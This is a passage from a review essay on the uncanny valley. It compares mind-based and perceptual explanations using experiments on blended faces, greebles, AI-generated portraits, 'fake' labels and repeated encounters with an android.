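| An ordinary person | None | None |

Jentsch's traveller, who sat on a tree trunk that proved to be a snake, belongs in the third row. The story favours prediction error, although a giant snake is frightening for other reasons. A better test would have an actor pose as a waxwork, then move, in front of people with nothing to fear. For the fourth row, the British Psychological Society mentions Boston Dynamics' robot dogs, which look like machines and move gracefully. If people found such robots as eerie as an android, the dehumanisation account would not easily explain it. If people found them merely impressive, prediction error would need an extra rule to explain why one kind of mismatch disturbs people and the other doesn't.

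In the second row, the existing experiments bear most directly on the choice between the accounts. Saygin's participants knew the android was a robot but still had a distinctive response to it, which fits the prediction-error account. A supporter of the dehumanisation account could answer that a robot's face still looks alive for an instant each time it appears, even to viewers who know what it is, so they repeatedly attribute a mind to it and then withdraw the attribution. Participants' ratings of how alive and how eerie the android looked in each clip would have tested this answer, but the scanner study collected neither.

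## Explanations that do not involve minds

Prediction error can arise without anyone seeing a mind in an android, and several other explanations do not involve minds. In these, the unease comes from difficulty in deciding what a thing is, from features that do not belong together, or from departures from a familiar pattern. If one of them is right, an android is eerie for much the same reason as a cat's face with its eyes upside down, and what people think about the android's mind is not central to the effect.

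### Things that are hard to classify

Jentsch attributed uncanny feelings to doubt about whether a thing is alive. In *Categorization difficulty is associated with negative evaluation in the “uncanny valley” phenomenon*, Yamada, Kawabe and Ihaya (2012) proposed that doubt about any category might be enough to cause them. Citing evidence that people prefer things they can process easily, they reasoned that people should dislike things that are hard to classify.

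In one experiment, researchers blended three pictures in pairs: a real face, a stuffed toy of Charlie Brown and the cartoon character Shinji Ikari. Each pair produced a series of 11 pictures in equal steps. Twelve observers sorted the pictures into the pair's two categories as fast as they could and, in a separate task, rated how much they liked each one. They liked pictures less the longer they took to sort them, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. Between the real face and the toy, sorting was slowest 35% of the way along, observers were most evenly split between the two categories at 38.5%, and liking was lowest at 38.8%.

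Ten more observers did the same with a beagle, a cartoon Snoopy and a stuffed Snoopy, and the pattern held although none of the pictures showed a human. It did not hold in a third experiment, which used blends of two men's faces or of a man's and a woman's. People were slow to sort the middle pictures but liked them about as much as the others. Yamada and colleagues suggest that difficulty in sorting bothers people only when the two categories are very different. The reason, they suggest, is that people avoid strangers, who might harm them, and a thing that fits no category seems strange. In line with this, Sasaki, Ihaya and Yamada (2017) found in *Avoidance of Novelty Contributes to the Uncanny Valley* that certain blends of dolls and photographs seemed eerier to people who tend to hold back from possible threats.

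The clearest example that doesn't involve minds comes from shapes. Yamada and Sasaki (2025), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon*, discuss experiments by another Sasaki and colleagues, who blended figures such as a circle and a square. People took longer to classify the intermediate shapes and liked them less. *The categorization difficulty contributes to the uncanny valley without animacy*, a conference abstract, reports the same pattern. These shapes don't seem alive, so no mind-based account can explain why people like them less. But the participants rated how much they liked the shapes, not how eerie they were, and people can dislike a shape without finding it uncanny.

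#### Flaws in the blended pictures

In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) suspect that blending degraded Yamada's pictures. Doubled features and blurred outlines are worst in the middle of a continuum, where the pictures are also hardest to classify. Yamada and colleagues made each continuum from a single pair of very dissimilar images and left the hair and ears visible. Two of the twelve observers said afterwards that they had rated the pictures by how much blending noise they could see. Yamada and colleagues excluded those two, but the other ten may have reacted to the same noise without mentioning it.

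This criticism also accounts for the third experiment, because two photographs of real people blend more cleanly than a photograph and a cartoon. It accounts less well for where the dips fell. When the real human face was one of the pair, liking was lowest between 36% and 39% of the way along, and the margins of error exclude the midpoint. Blending noise probably caused some of the dislike, but it is unclear whether it caused all of it.

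Marcus Cheetham's group at the University of Zurich made cleaner continua for *Arousal, valence, and the uncanny valley* (Cheetham, Wu and colleagues, 2015). They modelled 20 computer-made faces on photographs of 20 men, hid the hair and ears behind an oval frame, and blended each pair. As participants looked at the faces, the researchers recorded the late positivity, a brain response that grows with emotional arousal, and the activity of a muscle used in frowning. Participants then rated how pleasant and how arousing each face was. The late positivity and the ratings worsened steadily from the human end to the computer-made end, and the most ambiguous faces did not provoke especially negative feelings. Another 30 people rated how familiar or strange the faces felt, with the same result.

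Cheetham, Suter and Jancke (2014), in *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley*, studied a different difficulty, telling two similar faces apart. Viewers saw two nearby blends, then one of them again, and had to say which it was. They were better at this for ambiguous faces than for clearly human ones. Faces in pairs that were harder to tell apart felt more familiar rather than stranger, and this link was strongest for ambiguous faces. Cheetham and colleagues called this a "happy valley".

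#### The boundary and the valley

These results would be decisive if Cheetham's continua had covered the valley, but they may not have. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues point out in *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020) that a continuum beginning with a very human-looking avatar may start on the far side of the valley, where liking can only rise. They therefore avoided blends and expanded the earlier set of 80 robots to 182 faces, 122 of real robots and 60 of people.

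The study was preregistered, and 358 participants at six universities in four countries completed it. They rated how human each face looked, sorted the faces into robots and humans, and rated how likable the faces were, with about a week between tasks so that one would not influence the next. During the sorting, the researchers tracked participants' mouse movements, because people who are unsure between two answers tend to change direction on the way to a button or move towards the wrong one first. The table shows where the main events fell on the −100 to 100 scale of human likeness.

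| What happened | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| First peak in liking | −80.9 |
| Lowest liking | −23.6 |
| Most changes of direction with the mouse | 34.3 |
| Boundary between "robot" and "human" | 42.5 |
| Highest liking | 93.2 |
| Widest detours with the mouse | 95.3 |

The least likable faces were far from the boundary, and people almost always sorted them as robots. The most ambiguous faces were not, on average, disliked. In Yam's earlier 50-millisecond experiment, which used some of the same robots, the eeriest faces were also not the hardest to sort.

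Mathur and colleagues also used mediation tests to check whether human likeness affects liking through confusion. Their three main measures of confusion accounted for between −2% and 8% of the effect. (A negative share means the indirect effect ran the other way.) These tests are less conclusive than they look, because the interval for one measure ran from −6% to 48%, so confusion could still account for a sizeable share. The tests also covered only a step up from the average face, where liking is already rising out of the valley, so they do not show what makes liking fall into it. The distance between the valley and the boundary is much better evidence.

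The experiment's result counts against confusion between robots and humans, but Jentsch meant a slightly different uncertainty, about whether something is alive. A viewer can have some of that uncertainty while being sure that a face belongs to a robot, and the participants in this experiment did not sort faces into living and lifeless. Confusion also fails to explain why some things that are easy to classify, such as skeletons, are eerie.

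### Features that do not match

The perceptual mismatch account holds that a face can be easy to classify and still look wrong because its parts differ in realism. Mathur and colleagues distinguish this from confusion. Two faces may look equally human overall, although one is moderately human all over and the other combines lifelike skin with a mechanical mouth and eyes. The confusion account predicts the same reaction to both, while the mismatch account predicts that only the second is eerie.

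Kätsyri and colleagues describe the best-known test of mismatched realism, in which Seyama and Nagayama (2007) varied the realism of the eyes separately from that of the rest of the face. People reacted worst when the gap between the two was widest, whether the eyes or the rest of the face was artificial. They also reacted badly to enlarged eyes, most strongly on fully human faces. MacDorman and colleagues got the same two results in 2009.

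A mismatch between appearance and voice can also be eerie. Mitchell and colleagues presented a robot and a person, each with either a synthetic or a human voice. The robot with the human voice and the person with the synthetic one were eerier than the matching pairs. The experiment used only one robot and one person, so something peculiar to either could have affected the result.

Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed how often tests had supported each explanation. From 125 candidate studies, they kept 17 that had checked how human their pictures looked and used suitable ratings and statistics, making exceptions for two studies whose changes in realism were obvious. Only one of eight results showed a dip in liking when researchers simply varied human likeness. Neither of the two usable tests of confusion supported that explanation. All four tests of mismatched realism supported the mismatch explanation,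 and three of four tests supported the explanation based on unnatural features on human-like faces.

Four out of four is a weak basis for a general claim. One of the four was Gray and Wegner's paper, where people read about a supercomputer that could feel, so the mismatch was between ideas rather than visible features such as eyes and skin. Another was the experiment with only one robot and one person. Kätsyri and colleagues admit that counting passes and failures is cruder than pooling effect sizes, but the studies were too varied, and too few had reported effect sizes, for pooling.

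MacDorman and a colleague later compared the two explanations directly and concluded that inconsistent realism matters and uncertainty about categories does not. In *When categorization-based stranger avoidance explains the uncanny valley*, Kawabe, Sasaki and colleagues (2016) reply that the central part of the inconsistent-realism proposal is also compatible with their own confusion account. The reply is reasonable, since artificial eyes in a real face could also make the face harder to categorize. But it doesn't explain why people disliked Mathur's robots, which they categorized easily.

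Mismatched realism between facial features can't be the only thing that makes an artificial face eerier. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) found that halving the realism of the whole face raised eeriness by 0.72 standard deviations, while halving it for the eyes and mouth alone raised it by 0.26. Reducing realism uniformly across the face creates no obvious mismatch.

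Mismatch explains some cases that are difficult to explain with the mind-based accounts. Like the conflicting cues in Moore's model, a mismatch persists when viewers know they are looking at a robot. Mismatch can also explain why the silver face on the healthcare robot in Auckland seemed eerie.

The mismatch account does not explain why some mismatches please people. Diel and MacDorman point out that make-up makes women considerably more attractive, even though it leaves some features looking less realistic than the rest of the face. Slightly enlarged eyes have the same effect. The account still lacks a rule for telling pleasant mismatches from eerie ones.

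The evidence also comes largely from experiments on eyes, which viewers rely on most to judge whether a face looks alive. Replacing real eyes with artificial ones creates a mismatch but also makes the face look less alive, so these experiments can't show whether people are reacting to the mismatch or to the loss of lifelikeness. Separating the two effects requires testing objects that can look wrong but never looked alive.

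### Departures from a familiar pattern

Diel and MacDorman included such objects in an experiment designed to test nine classes of theory. They used the Thatcher illusion, in which the eyes and mouth are turned upside down within an upright face. The face looks grotesque, but the grotesqueness disappears when the whole picture is turned upside down, because inversion disrupts configural processing. The researchers altered human and cat faces this way, and did something similar to houses by inverting the front door and at least two windows.

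There were ten classes of stimulus, with five pictures in each. Besides the ordinary and altered humans, cats and houses, they included faces with grossly distorted proportions, people with severe facial disfigurements, diseased body parts and greebles. Greebles are computer-made objects with a body and a few protruding parts, invented so that nobody would have seen one before. The 136 participants rated every picture online on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences in average eeriness rating between classes.

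| Eerier pictures | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with distorted proportions | Ordinary faces | 55.1 |
| People with facial disfigurements | Ordinary faces | 52.5 |
| Faces with inverted eyes and mouth | Ordinary faces | 49.1 |
| Diseased body parts | Ordinary faces | 41.5 |
| Cats with inverted eyes and mouth | Ordinary cats | 30.9 |
| Greebles | Ordinary faces, cats and houses | 26.7 |
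| Houses with inverted doors and windows | Ordinary houses | 13.0 |

The same kind of alteration was eerier in a human face than in a cat's, and eerier in a cat's than in a house. Diel and MacDorman scored each class of theory by how many of nine effects, including these two, it had predicted. Theories based on configural processing predicted eight, as did the idea that unusual features are eerie in proportion to a thing's human likeness. Theories based on avoiding threats such as disease predicted seven, mismatch six, novelty five and confusion about categories three.

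The scoring favours theories that make many predictions. The study found all nine effects, so no theory lost a point for a wrong prediction, and a theory could fall behind only by not predicting some of the effects. A crude rule that anything odd is eerie would have scored well. Diel and MacDorman concede that the totals depend partly on which hypotheses they chose, and they advise readers to look at each result separately.

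The study did not test explanations based on attributing or withdrawing a mind. The closest it came was an empathy questionnaire, based on the idea that people feel uneasy when they empathise with something they know to be lifeless. If so, people with higher empathy scores should have found the pictures eerier, but the scores were almost uncorrelated with eeriness (r = −0.07).

The houses matter most here, because people do not think houses have minds. But the difference was only 13 points, and the scale makes it hard to interpret. Participants placed each picture between "eerie" and "routine", "creepy" and "bland", and "weird" and "dull". A house with an upside-down door is not routine or dull, so it would score higher even if nobody found it creepy. Wheatley and colleagues also noted that people see faces in house fronts, so an inverted window may distort a perceived face. The difference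 was larger for cats, but they are a weaker test because most people think cats have minds.

#### Training people on greebles

If departures from a familiar pattern cause unease, people who learn a new pattern should find departures from it unsettling. Diel and Lewis (2022) tested this in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*. They trained 21 students for about an hour a day over five days to recognise 30 greebles by name and family. Another 24 students had no training. Both groups then rated normal greebles and distorted ones, in which the researchers had moved and rotated three of the four protruding parts.

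The untrained students found the distorted greebles about as uncanny as the normal ones (d = 0.14, not reliable), while the trained students found the distorted ones much more uncanny than the normal ones (d = 1.2). Growing fondness for the normal greebles can't explain the whole difference, because the trained students also rated the distorted ones as more uncanny than the untrained students did (d = 0.66). Novelty can't explain it either, because all greebles were newer to the untrained students.

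Diel and Lewis's greeble study is the best evidence that learning a pattern is enough to make departures from it uncanny. An inherited fear of disease or of bad mates would not apply to greebles, because they were invented for the laboratory. However, Diel and Lewis point out an alternative explanation. Greebles look a little like animals, and earlier research has linked greeble training with animacy, so the trained students may have come to see greebles as living things. The distorted ones might then have seemed ambiguously alive, or less alive than the undistorted ones. Diel and Lewis did not ask how alive the greebles looked.

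#### Faces that move out of time

The same idea applies to the timing of movement, where it overlaps with Saygin's work on broken predictions. In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions*, Diel, Sato and colleagues (2023) showed 64 Japanese volunteers short videos of a person, an android called Nikola and a computer-made character, each forming a happy or angry expression. In some versions the upper half of the face moved late, with one side lagging further behind than the other.

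The delays made the upright android more uncanny for both expressions (d = 0.78 for anger and 0.87 for happiness). They had a similar but smaller effect on the human face, and affected the computer-made face only when it was happy. The change in timing made a real person's face uncanny even though its skin, eyes and features stayed the same. A supporter of the dehumanisation account could answer that badly timed expressions make a person look mechanical, which is how Jentsch explained why an epileptic fit frightens onlookers.

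The researchers also turned the videos upside down, which should weaken the effect if viewers detect the delay through configural processing. This weakened the effect in two of five cases, the angry person and the happy android, but not for the happy person, the angry android or the happy computer-made face. The link with configural processing is therefore doubtful, even if the effect of timing is real.

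#### A straight line in place of a valley

Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, turned these findings into a general model. In it, uncanniness rises in a straight line with distortion, and the line is steeper for kinds of face that people know well:

uncanniness = a + (b + c × specialisation) × distortion

Here a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. Specialisation measures how far people rely on skills that work only on upright faces of that kind:

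specialisation = 1 − (recognition accuracy upside down / recognition accuracy upright)

Specialisation is 0.25 if people recognise 80% of upright faces and 60% of inverted ones, and zero if they recognise both equally well.

Straight-line relationships can produce an uncanny valley that is not built into the model, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a toy robot departs from its usual pattern by 4 units, but people barely notice, so each unit adds 2 points of uncanniness and the total is 8. An android departs from the human pattern by only 3 units, but each adds 12 points, so the total is 36. An ordinary person departs from the human pattern by half a unit and scores 6. When the three scores are plotted against human likeness, uncanniness rises sharply from the toy robot to the android, then falls again for the person.

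To test this, Diel and Lewis showed 120 psychology students real faces, cartoon versions, drawings, computer-made faces and robots. They also made four increasingly distorted versions of each face by moving the eyes closer together or further apart and shifting the mouth. The students rated how uncanny all the faces were and took a memory test with upright and inverted faces, which the researchers used to calculate specialisation. Inversion reliably impaired memory for real and cartoon faces but not for the other three types. As predicted, distortion raised uncanniness more where specialisation was greater.

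The same ratings also formed a conventional valley when the researchers plotted them against human likeness. The new model fitted only slightly better, explaining 46% of the variation against 43%. It included human likeness and type of face as well as distortion and specialisation, so it was not the simpler model, and its better fit does not show that researchers can drop human likeness from the explanation. The study was not preregistered, and with only five types of face, other differences between them could have affected the slopes.

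The model is better than any mind-based account at covering cats, greebles and houses with the same rule as androids. It also makes predictions unrelated to minds, such as that an android should be eerier to people used to faces of its apparent ethnicity. But it does not explain why a departure from a familiar pattern should feel eerie instead of ugly or funny. The trained students in the greeble experiment also found the distorted greebles less attractive, so the effect was not confined to uncanniness.

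None of these perceptual accounts explains cases where only people's beliefs differ, as with Gray and Wegner's readers, Stein and Ohler's participants and the hotel guests in Japan. Diel and MacDorman accept that aversion to altered houses may have a different mechanism from aversion to androids or to computers with feelings, and that more than one theory may be necessary.

### Whether mismatch and dehumanisation compete

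Wang and colleagues answer most of this evidence by arguing that mismatch describes the input, while dehumanisation describes the process. If so, the two explanations do not compete, and every finding about mismatched eyes is compatible with the dehumanisation hypothesis.

The distinction between what triggers a reaction and how it does so is fair in general. Knowing that chopped onions make people cry doesn't rule out an account of how the vapour irritates the eye. But dehumanisation is only one possible process. Mismatched eyes could also disrupt configural processing, produce a prediction error or make the face laborious to classify, and each of these might lead to unease without the viewer ever attributing a mind to the face. Evidence about the input is compatible with all of these processes, so it can't favour dehumanisation over the others.

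The hypothesis remains testable after this reply, provided its supporters don't count every eerie face as a case of dehumanisation, whatever viewers thought of it. If the hypothesis is right, eerie figures must lose apparent life, the eeriest must lose the most, and figures that never seemed alive should not cause unease. Mismatch alone implies none of these predictions. Researchers can test them by measuring how alive a figure looks separately from how eerie it is.

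The results for altered houses already count somewhat against the last prediction. Supporters of the hypothesis could say that an odd house is weird rather than eerie, and they may be right, given the scale Diel and MacDorman used. But they would have to say beforehand how to tell the two feelings apart. If they call a feeling eerie only when a mind was involved, the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

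A version of the greeble experiment could test whether eeriness depends on withdrawing a mind. Diel and Lewis suggest that simple patterns such as checkerboards might also become uncanny when distorted, given enough familiarity. Researchers could train one group on greebles and another on checkerboards, then ask both how alive and how eerie the normal and distorted versions look. If distorted checkerboards became as eerie as distorted greebles while nobody rated any checkerboard as alive, eeriness would not require withdrawing a mind. If only the greebles became eerie, and mostly for participants who rated the distorted ones as less alive than the normal ones, the result would support the dehumanisation account, and mismatch alone would not explain it.

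## AI-generated faces, labels and repeated meetings

The features that show an android isn't a person, such as stiff silicone skin, are often the same ones that might disturb people. AI-generated faces can separate a face's appearance from the knowledge that it is artificial, because many viewers never notice that the faces aren't real. Researchers can also label an ordinary photograph as fake, so that viewers think it is artificial. People who have met the same robot several times already know what it is, so finding out can't explain any unease they still feel.

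### Faces that pass for real

By 2022, software could make portraits of nonexistent people that viewers could not tell from photographs. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one program generates faces while another tries to tell them from real photographs. This competition makes the faces more convincing. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) reports that 315 people who sorted 128 of Nightingale and Farid's faces as real or generated were right 48.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Another 223 people rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

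In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data and found a difference by race that the average had hidden. People judged white AI faces to be human 69.5% of the time, but photographs of white people only 52.2% of the time. Other faces showed no such gap (50.5% and 51.3%), perhaps because about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training set were white. Miller and colleagues then had 124 white Americans judge the white faces, got much the same result, and named the effect hyperrealism. Viewers who were only guessing would have judged both kinds of face to be human equally often, so these viewers noticed some difference and took it as a sign of a real person.

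To find out what the participants had noticed, the researchers asked other people to each rate the faces on one of 14 attributes, without mentioning AI. They excluded the 7% who guessed that some faces were artificial, which left 610 raters. Faces whose eyes looked alive were more likely to pass as human, which fits Looser and Wheatley's finding about eyes. But this explained almost none of the AI faces' advantage, and their well-balanced proportions explained the most. A program trained on the average ratings sorted 94% of the faces correctly, so people could see the differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Participants who made the most mistakes about AI faces also tended to be the most confident.

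More recent results vary. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that viewers recognised only 20% of faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic. Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, report that 25 university students recognised 33% of StyleGAN2 faces as synthetic.

People did better in two other studies from 2026. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people faces made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to make a picture. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds. Sulimani and colleagues tested 54 people with faces from a website called Generated Photos, shown in grey and cropped to an oval. The table gives the shares of faces that people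 took for real, some of them converted from the researchers' accuracy figures.

| Source of the AI faces | AI faces taken for real | Real faces taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, white faces (2023) | 66% | 51% |
| ChatGPT (2025) | 80% | 62% |
| StyleGAN2 (2026) | 67% | 62% |
| Generated Photos (2026) | 35% | 65% |
| Adobe Firefly (2026) | 43% | 74% |

In the last two rows, people were right about 65% of the time, and the procedures may have helped them. Ivory and colleagues began with labelled examples of both kinds of face and a few practice trials with feedback. Sulimani and colleagues had participants rate each face for attractiveness and pick it out in a memory test before sorting it. Their real faces also came from a research database and their AI faces from a commercial website, so the two sets may have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

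How real a face looks also depends on the software that generated it. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* tested whether diffusion models had passed through the uncanny valley, as GANs seem to have done, and found their faces less photo-real. But the headline of Lancaster University's article on the study, *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, suggests that this did not make people wary.

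Skill at recognising faces helps people spot AI-generated ones only to a limited extent. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers" with exceptional face-recognition ability, and concludes that most people overestimate how well they can spot a fake. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, report that super-recognisers have an advantage over other viewers.

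Ivory and Nightingale also tested a popular explanation for why AI faces pass as real, that they are close to the average human face. They measured 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and confirmed that AI faces are closer to the average than real ones are. But within each group, the more average faces were no more likely to fool people. This complicates the idea that unease comes from departures from a familiar pattern, at least when the pattern is the average face shape.

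On the dehumanisation account, an artificial face that passes as real should cause no unease, because viewers never have to revise their impression that it is alive. People do rate such faces as attractive, familiar and trustworthy. But the mismatch account predicts the same thing, since a face that viewers can't tell from a photograph has no visibly clashing features. The evidence is also indirect, because these ratings did not include eeriness, and a face can be both attractive and eerie.

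### Differences that viewers don't notice

The brain may register more about these faces than people can report. Mind Matters (2022), quoting the University of Sydney, describes two experiments by Moshel and others. One group tried to sort 50 faces into real and computer-generated. The researchers recorded the brain activity of a different group, who did not know that half were fake, as they looked at the same pictures. From these recordings, the researchers could distinguish the two kinds of face with 54% accuracy, which is low but better than chance. *People frequently perceive AI generated faces as more authentic than real* (Dolan, 2023) presents this as the brain detecting fakes that people can't identify. That comparison is loose, because the judgements and the recordings came from different people doing different tasks.

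Dixon, DiCostanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception*, avoided this problem by scanning people's brains while they decided whether each face was real. Participants did no better than chance, but early visual regions on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to the real faces. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3 and the real ones from the photographs used to train it, so the two sets should have been similar in content.

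Dixon and colleagues take the result as a sign that early vision is sensitive to whether a face is authentic. Their conference abstract gives no sample size. These regions also respond to fine texture and contrast, which may differ between a photograph and a generated picture. They add that in Moshel's study, decoding began to work about 150 milliseconds after a face appeared. That is early enough for the same explanation to apply.

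Proverbio and Dosaikina recorded brain responses from 26 people who watched 440 faces and pressed a button whenever one had a bluish tint, a task unrelated to whether the faces were real. The N170 differed between AI and real faces. AI faces also produced larger responses between 250 and 450 milliseconds on several measures, including the late positivity.

This last result is surprising because the late positivity in Wheatley's recordings was larger for people than for dolls. If the signal reflects the perception of a mind, it should not be larger for AI faces, which belong to nobody, than for real ones, unless viewers think the AI faces are more human. Proverbio and Dosaikina attribute the larger response to the AI faces looking more familiar and appealing, which supports Wheatley and colleagues' caution that the signal might reflect familiarity or interest.

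The main lesson for theories of unease is that the brain can respond differently to two faces without the viewer withdrawing anything they attributed to either. A late difference between brain responses to androids and people is therefore evidence of withdrawal only if people's judgements change too. It also seems that the brain can register an irregularity without the viewer being repelled, since other students had rated Proverbio and Dosaikina's AI faces more attractive than the real ones (3.12 against 2.31 out of 5).

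To separate the effect of withdrawing mind attribution from that of strange looks, researchers could compare viewers who disagree about whether the same face is AI-made. They all see the same picture, so if those who think it is AI-made also find it eerier, that belief might be the cause. But the unease could just as well have produced the belief. In Sulimani and colleagues' study, 44% of participants said they had relied on a gut feeling or an emotional reaction. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing which viewers are told that the face is AI-made.

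### Faces given away by a label

Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, tested whether labelling a face as real or fake changes how people rate its expression. They showed 30 people in Berlin photographs of 180 real people with smiling, neutral or angry expressions, and told them that some of the pictures were AI-generated. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared at least a second before each face, which stayed on screen for 800 milliseconds. Participants then rated how positive or negative the expression was, from 1 to 101. Across the whole group, each picture carried each label equally often, so differences between the pictures can't explain the results.

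Participants rated smiles marked fake as slightly less positive than those marked real (73.1 against 75.0), and took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate them. The label did not reliably change ratings of neutral or angry faces. Eiserbeck and colleagues suggest that people stay on guard against an angry face whether or not the person is real, while a smile matters less if the person isn't real.

The researchers had predicted that the brain would respond less strongly to faces marked fake. They found no overall effect of the label at any stage, although they had planned the study to detect a modest difference. The late positivity showed no overall effect either, though it should have been smaller for the "fake" faces if it reflects the belief that a mind is present. Wheatley's team measured it at the front of the head, and Eiserbeck and colleagues measured it further back, so the two signals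 may not be quite the same.

Eiserbeck and colleagues gave more importance to the difference between the responses to smiling and neutral faces, which the table shows in microvolts. The P1 is an early response to simple properties such as contrast, and the early posterior negativity is a sign of reflexive emotional processing.

| Brain response | Time after the face appears | Smiling minus neutral, marked real | Smiling minus neutral, marked fake |
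|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 90–140 ms | −0.51 | −0.40 |
| N170 | 140–190 ms | −0.49 | −0.16 |
| Early posterior negativity | 200–350 ms | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Late positivity | 400–600 ms | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The difference was statistically reliable only for faces marked real in the first three rows, and only for faces marked fake in the last row. Eiserbeck and colleagues conclude that a smile loses some of its impact from the earliest stages of perception if people think it is fake, and that the brain then puts more effort into evaluating it. If that is right, knowledge can change how people see a face within about 100 milliseconds.

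The evidence that the label changed the response to smiles is weak, because the two columns did not differ reliably from each other in any row. Eiserbeck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the expressions may have been too intense for a label to have much effect. The two P1 figures are nearly the same, although only one was statistically significant.

The label also hardly changed the response to smiles. The early posterior negativity averaged 0.86 microvolts for smiles marked real and, based on the published averages, about 0.88 for those marked fake. The response to neutral faces changed more, though still only slightly, from 1.40 microvolts when marked real to 1.16 when marked fake.

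#### When the label arrives

Eiserbeck and colleagues did not ask whether the faces seemed warm, eerie or capable of having a mind, so their experiment tests the accounts of unease only indirectly. More importantly, participants got the information before they saw the face, as the hotel guests in Japan did, so they had little chance to take it for a living person first. The weak effect of the label is therefore compatible with the dehumanisation account.

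Showing the label late would be a better test. People could look at a photograph for several seconds, rate how alive the person looks, and only then learn that it is AI-generated. Their belief that they are looking at a human being would drop sharply, but the face would still look flawless. If the belief fell from 0.99 to 0.01, the information gained would be about 6.5 bits, compared with 1.8 bits for the android in the earlier example. The dehumanisation account therefore predicts strong unease, as does the prediction error account if unease depends on the size of the error. The mismatch account predicts none, because the picture has no mismatched features.

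If learning that a face was AI-generated did not disturb people, then ceasing to attribute a mind to it would not be enough to cause unease. Defenders of the dehumanisation account could reply that the face itself has to prompt this change, but they would then be conceding that appearance also matters. If people were disturbed, appearance alone would not easily explain the result. Researchers would also need a group who saw the label first, to separate the shock of finding out from a general dislike of AI-made pictures.

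Some people dislike AI-generated work in general. Eiserbeck and colleagues mention the musician Nick Cave, who called a song that ChatGPT had written in his style "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". Cave knew from the start that ChatGPT had written the song, so he didn't have to stop attributing a human mind to its author. One musician's reaction to a song proves little about faces, but it suggests that learning late that a face is AI-generated could upset people for reasons other than having to withdraw the mind they had attributed to it.

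Beliefs about whether a face is real also seem to affect behaviour. Sulimani and colleagues cite work in which people conformed more to faces they perceived as real, whether or not the faces were. But people may conform less to a face without finding it eerie.

### Meeting the same robot again

In the photograph experiments, people look at a face for a few seconds at most. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski and colleagues had 58 Japanese students meet a robot three times in about an hour. Some met Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a living man that can pass for a person for several seconds. The others met Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and hands. The researchers gave both robots a synthetic childlike voice and jerky movements, which were meant to make the android more uncanny.

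The students first watched a short video in which the robot introduced itself. They chatted with it briefly, then did two mock job interviews in which the robot was the interviewer and a hidden operator controlled it. The robot nodded and made approving sounds for half of the students and was dismissive towards the rest. After each meeting, the students rated the robot from behind a folding screen.

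Average eeriness fell slightly, from 3.25 out of 5 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, but the direct comparison between the two meetings wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The android was eerier than Robovie overall (3.31 against 3.01), and the gap stayed about the same across meetings. By the end, the android was about as eerie as Robovie had been after the first chat. A reaction-time test of how closely students associated the robot with eeriness showed no change.

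The students also rated the robot on traits that distinguish people from machines, such as warmth and sociability. These humanity ratings fell from 3.40 out of 7 after the first meeting to 2.86 after the third, while eeriness, if anything, also fell. If losing apparent humanity causes unease, eeriness should have risen. The humanity and eeriness ratings were also almost unrelated (r = 0.13).

This counts against a broad version of the dehumanisation account, in which any loss of humanity is unsettling, but less against the version that Wang and colleagues proposed. Their version describes a change within a second of first seeing a face. The students had already watched the video and talked with the robot before the first rating, so any such change was over. Much of the later fall may also reflect the robot's manners, because its attitude affected these ratings only once the interviews began.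 The correlation is weak evidence too, since neither scale was very reliable. With the lowest reliabilities reported, 0.62 and 0.65, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.63.

Students found the android eerier than Robovie but saw less human nature in it (2.74 against 3.16). Gray and Wegner's account predicts the opposite, because human nature traits are closely related to the capacity for experience. Złotowski and colleagues suggest that the android's realistic face led students to expect expressions, and that its fixed, stern look made it seem cold. This fits a failed expectation, and it would also fit dehumanisation if students had seen more human nature in the android at the start.

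The lasting gap in eeriness is harder for the dehumanisation account to explain. The students already knew from the video that the android was a robot, so they were not discovering this at each meeting. They are also unlikely to have briefly mistaken it for a person each time, since they rated it only slightly more human-like than Robovie (2.47 against 2.17 out of 5). The mismatch between an adult's face, a child's voice and a machine's movements does not depend on such a mistake, and it was still present at the third meeting.

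The drop in eeriness only partly fits the prediction-error account. Students should have learned how the android behaves, so its movements should have surprised them less each time. But eeriness fell equally for Robovie, whose looks and movements did not conflict. Złotowski and colleagues think ordinary familiarity explains this better, since new things often make people wary until they prove harmless. The experiment also used only one robot of each kind, and the researchers acknowledge that Robovie's big, childlike head may have made it look friendlier.

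Reactions reported outside the laboratory are milder still. Złotowski and colleagues describe interviews with visitors who had met an android at the Ars Electronica festival. Most did not mention an uncanny feeling. The interviews had no comparison group, and people who visit such a festival may be unusually open to robots.

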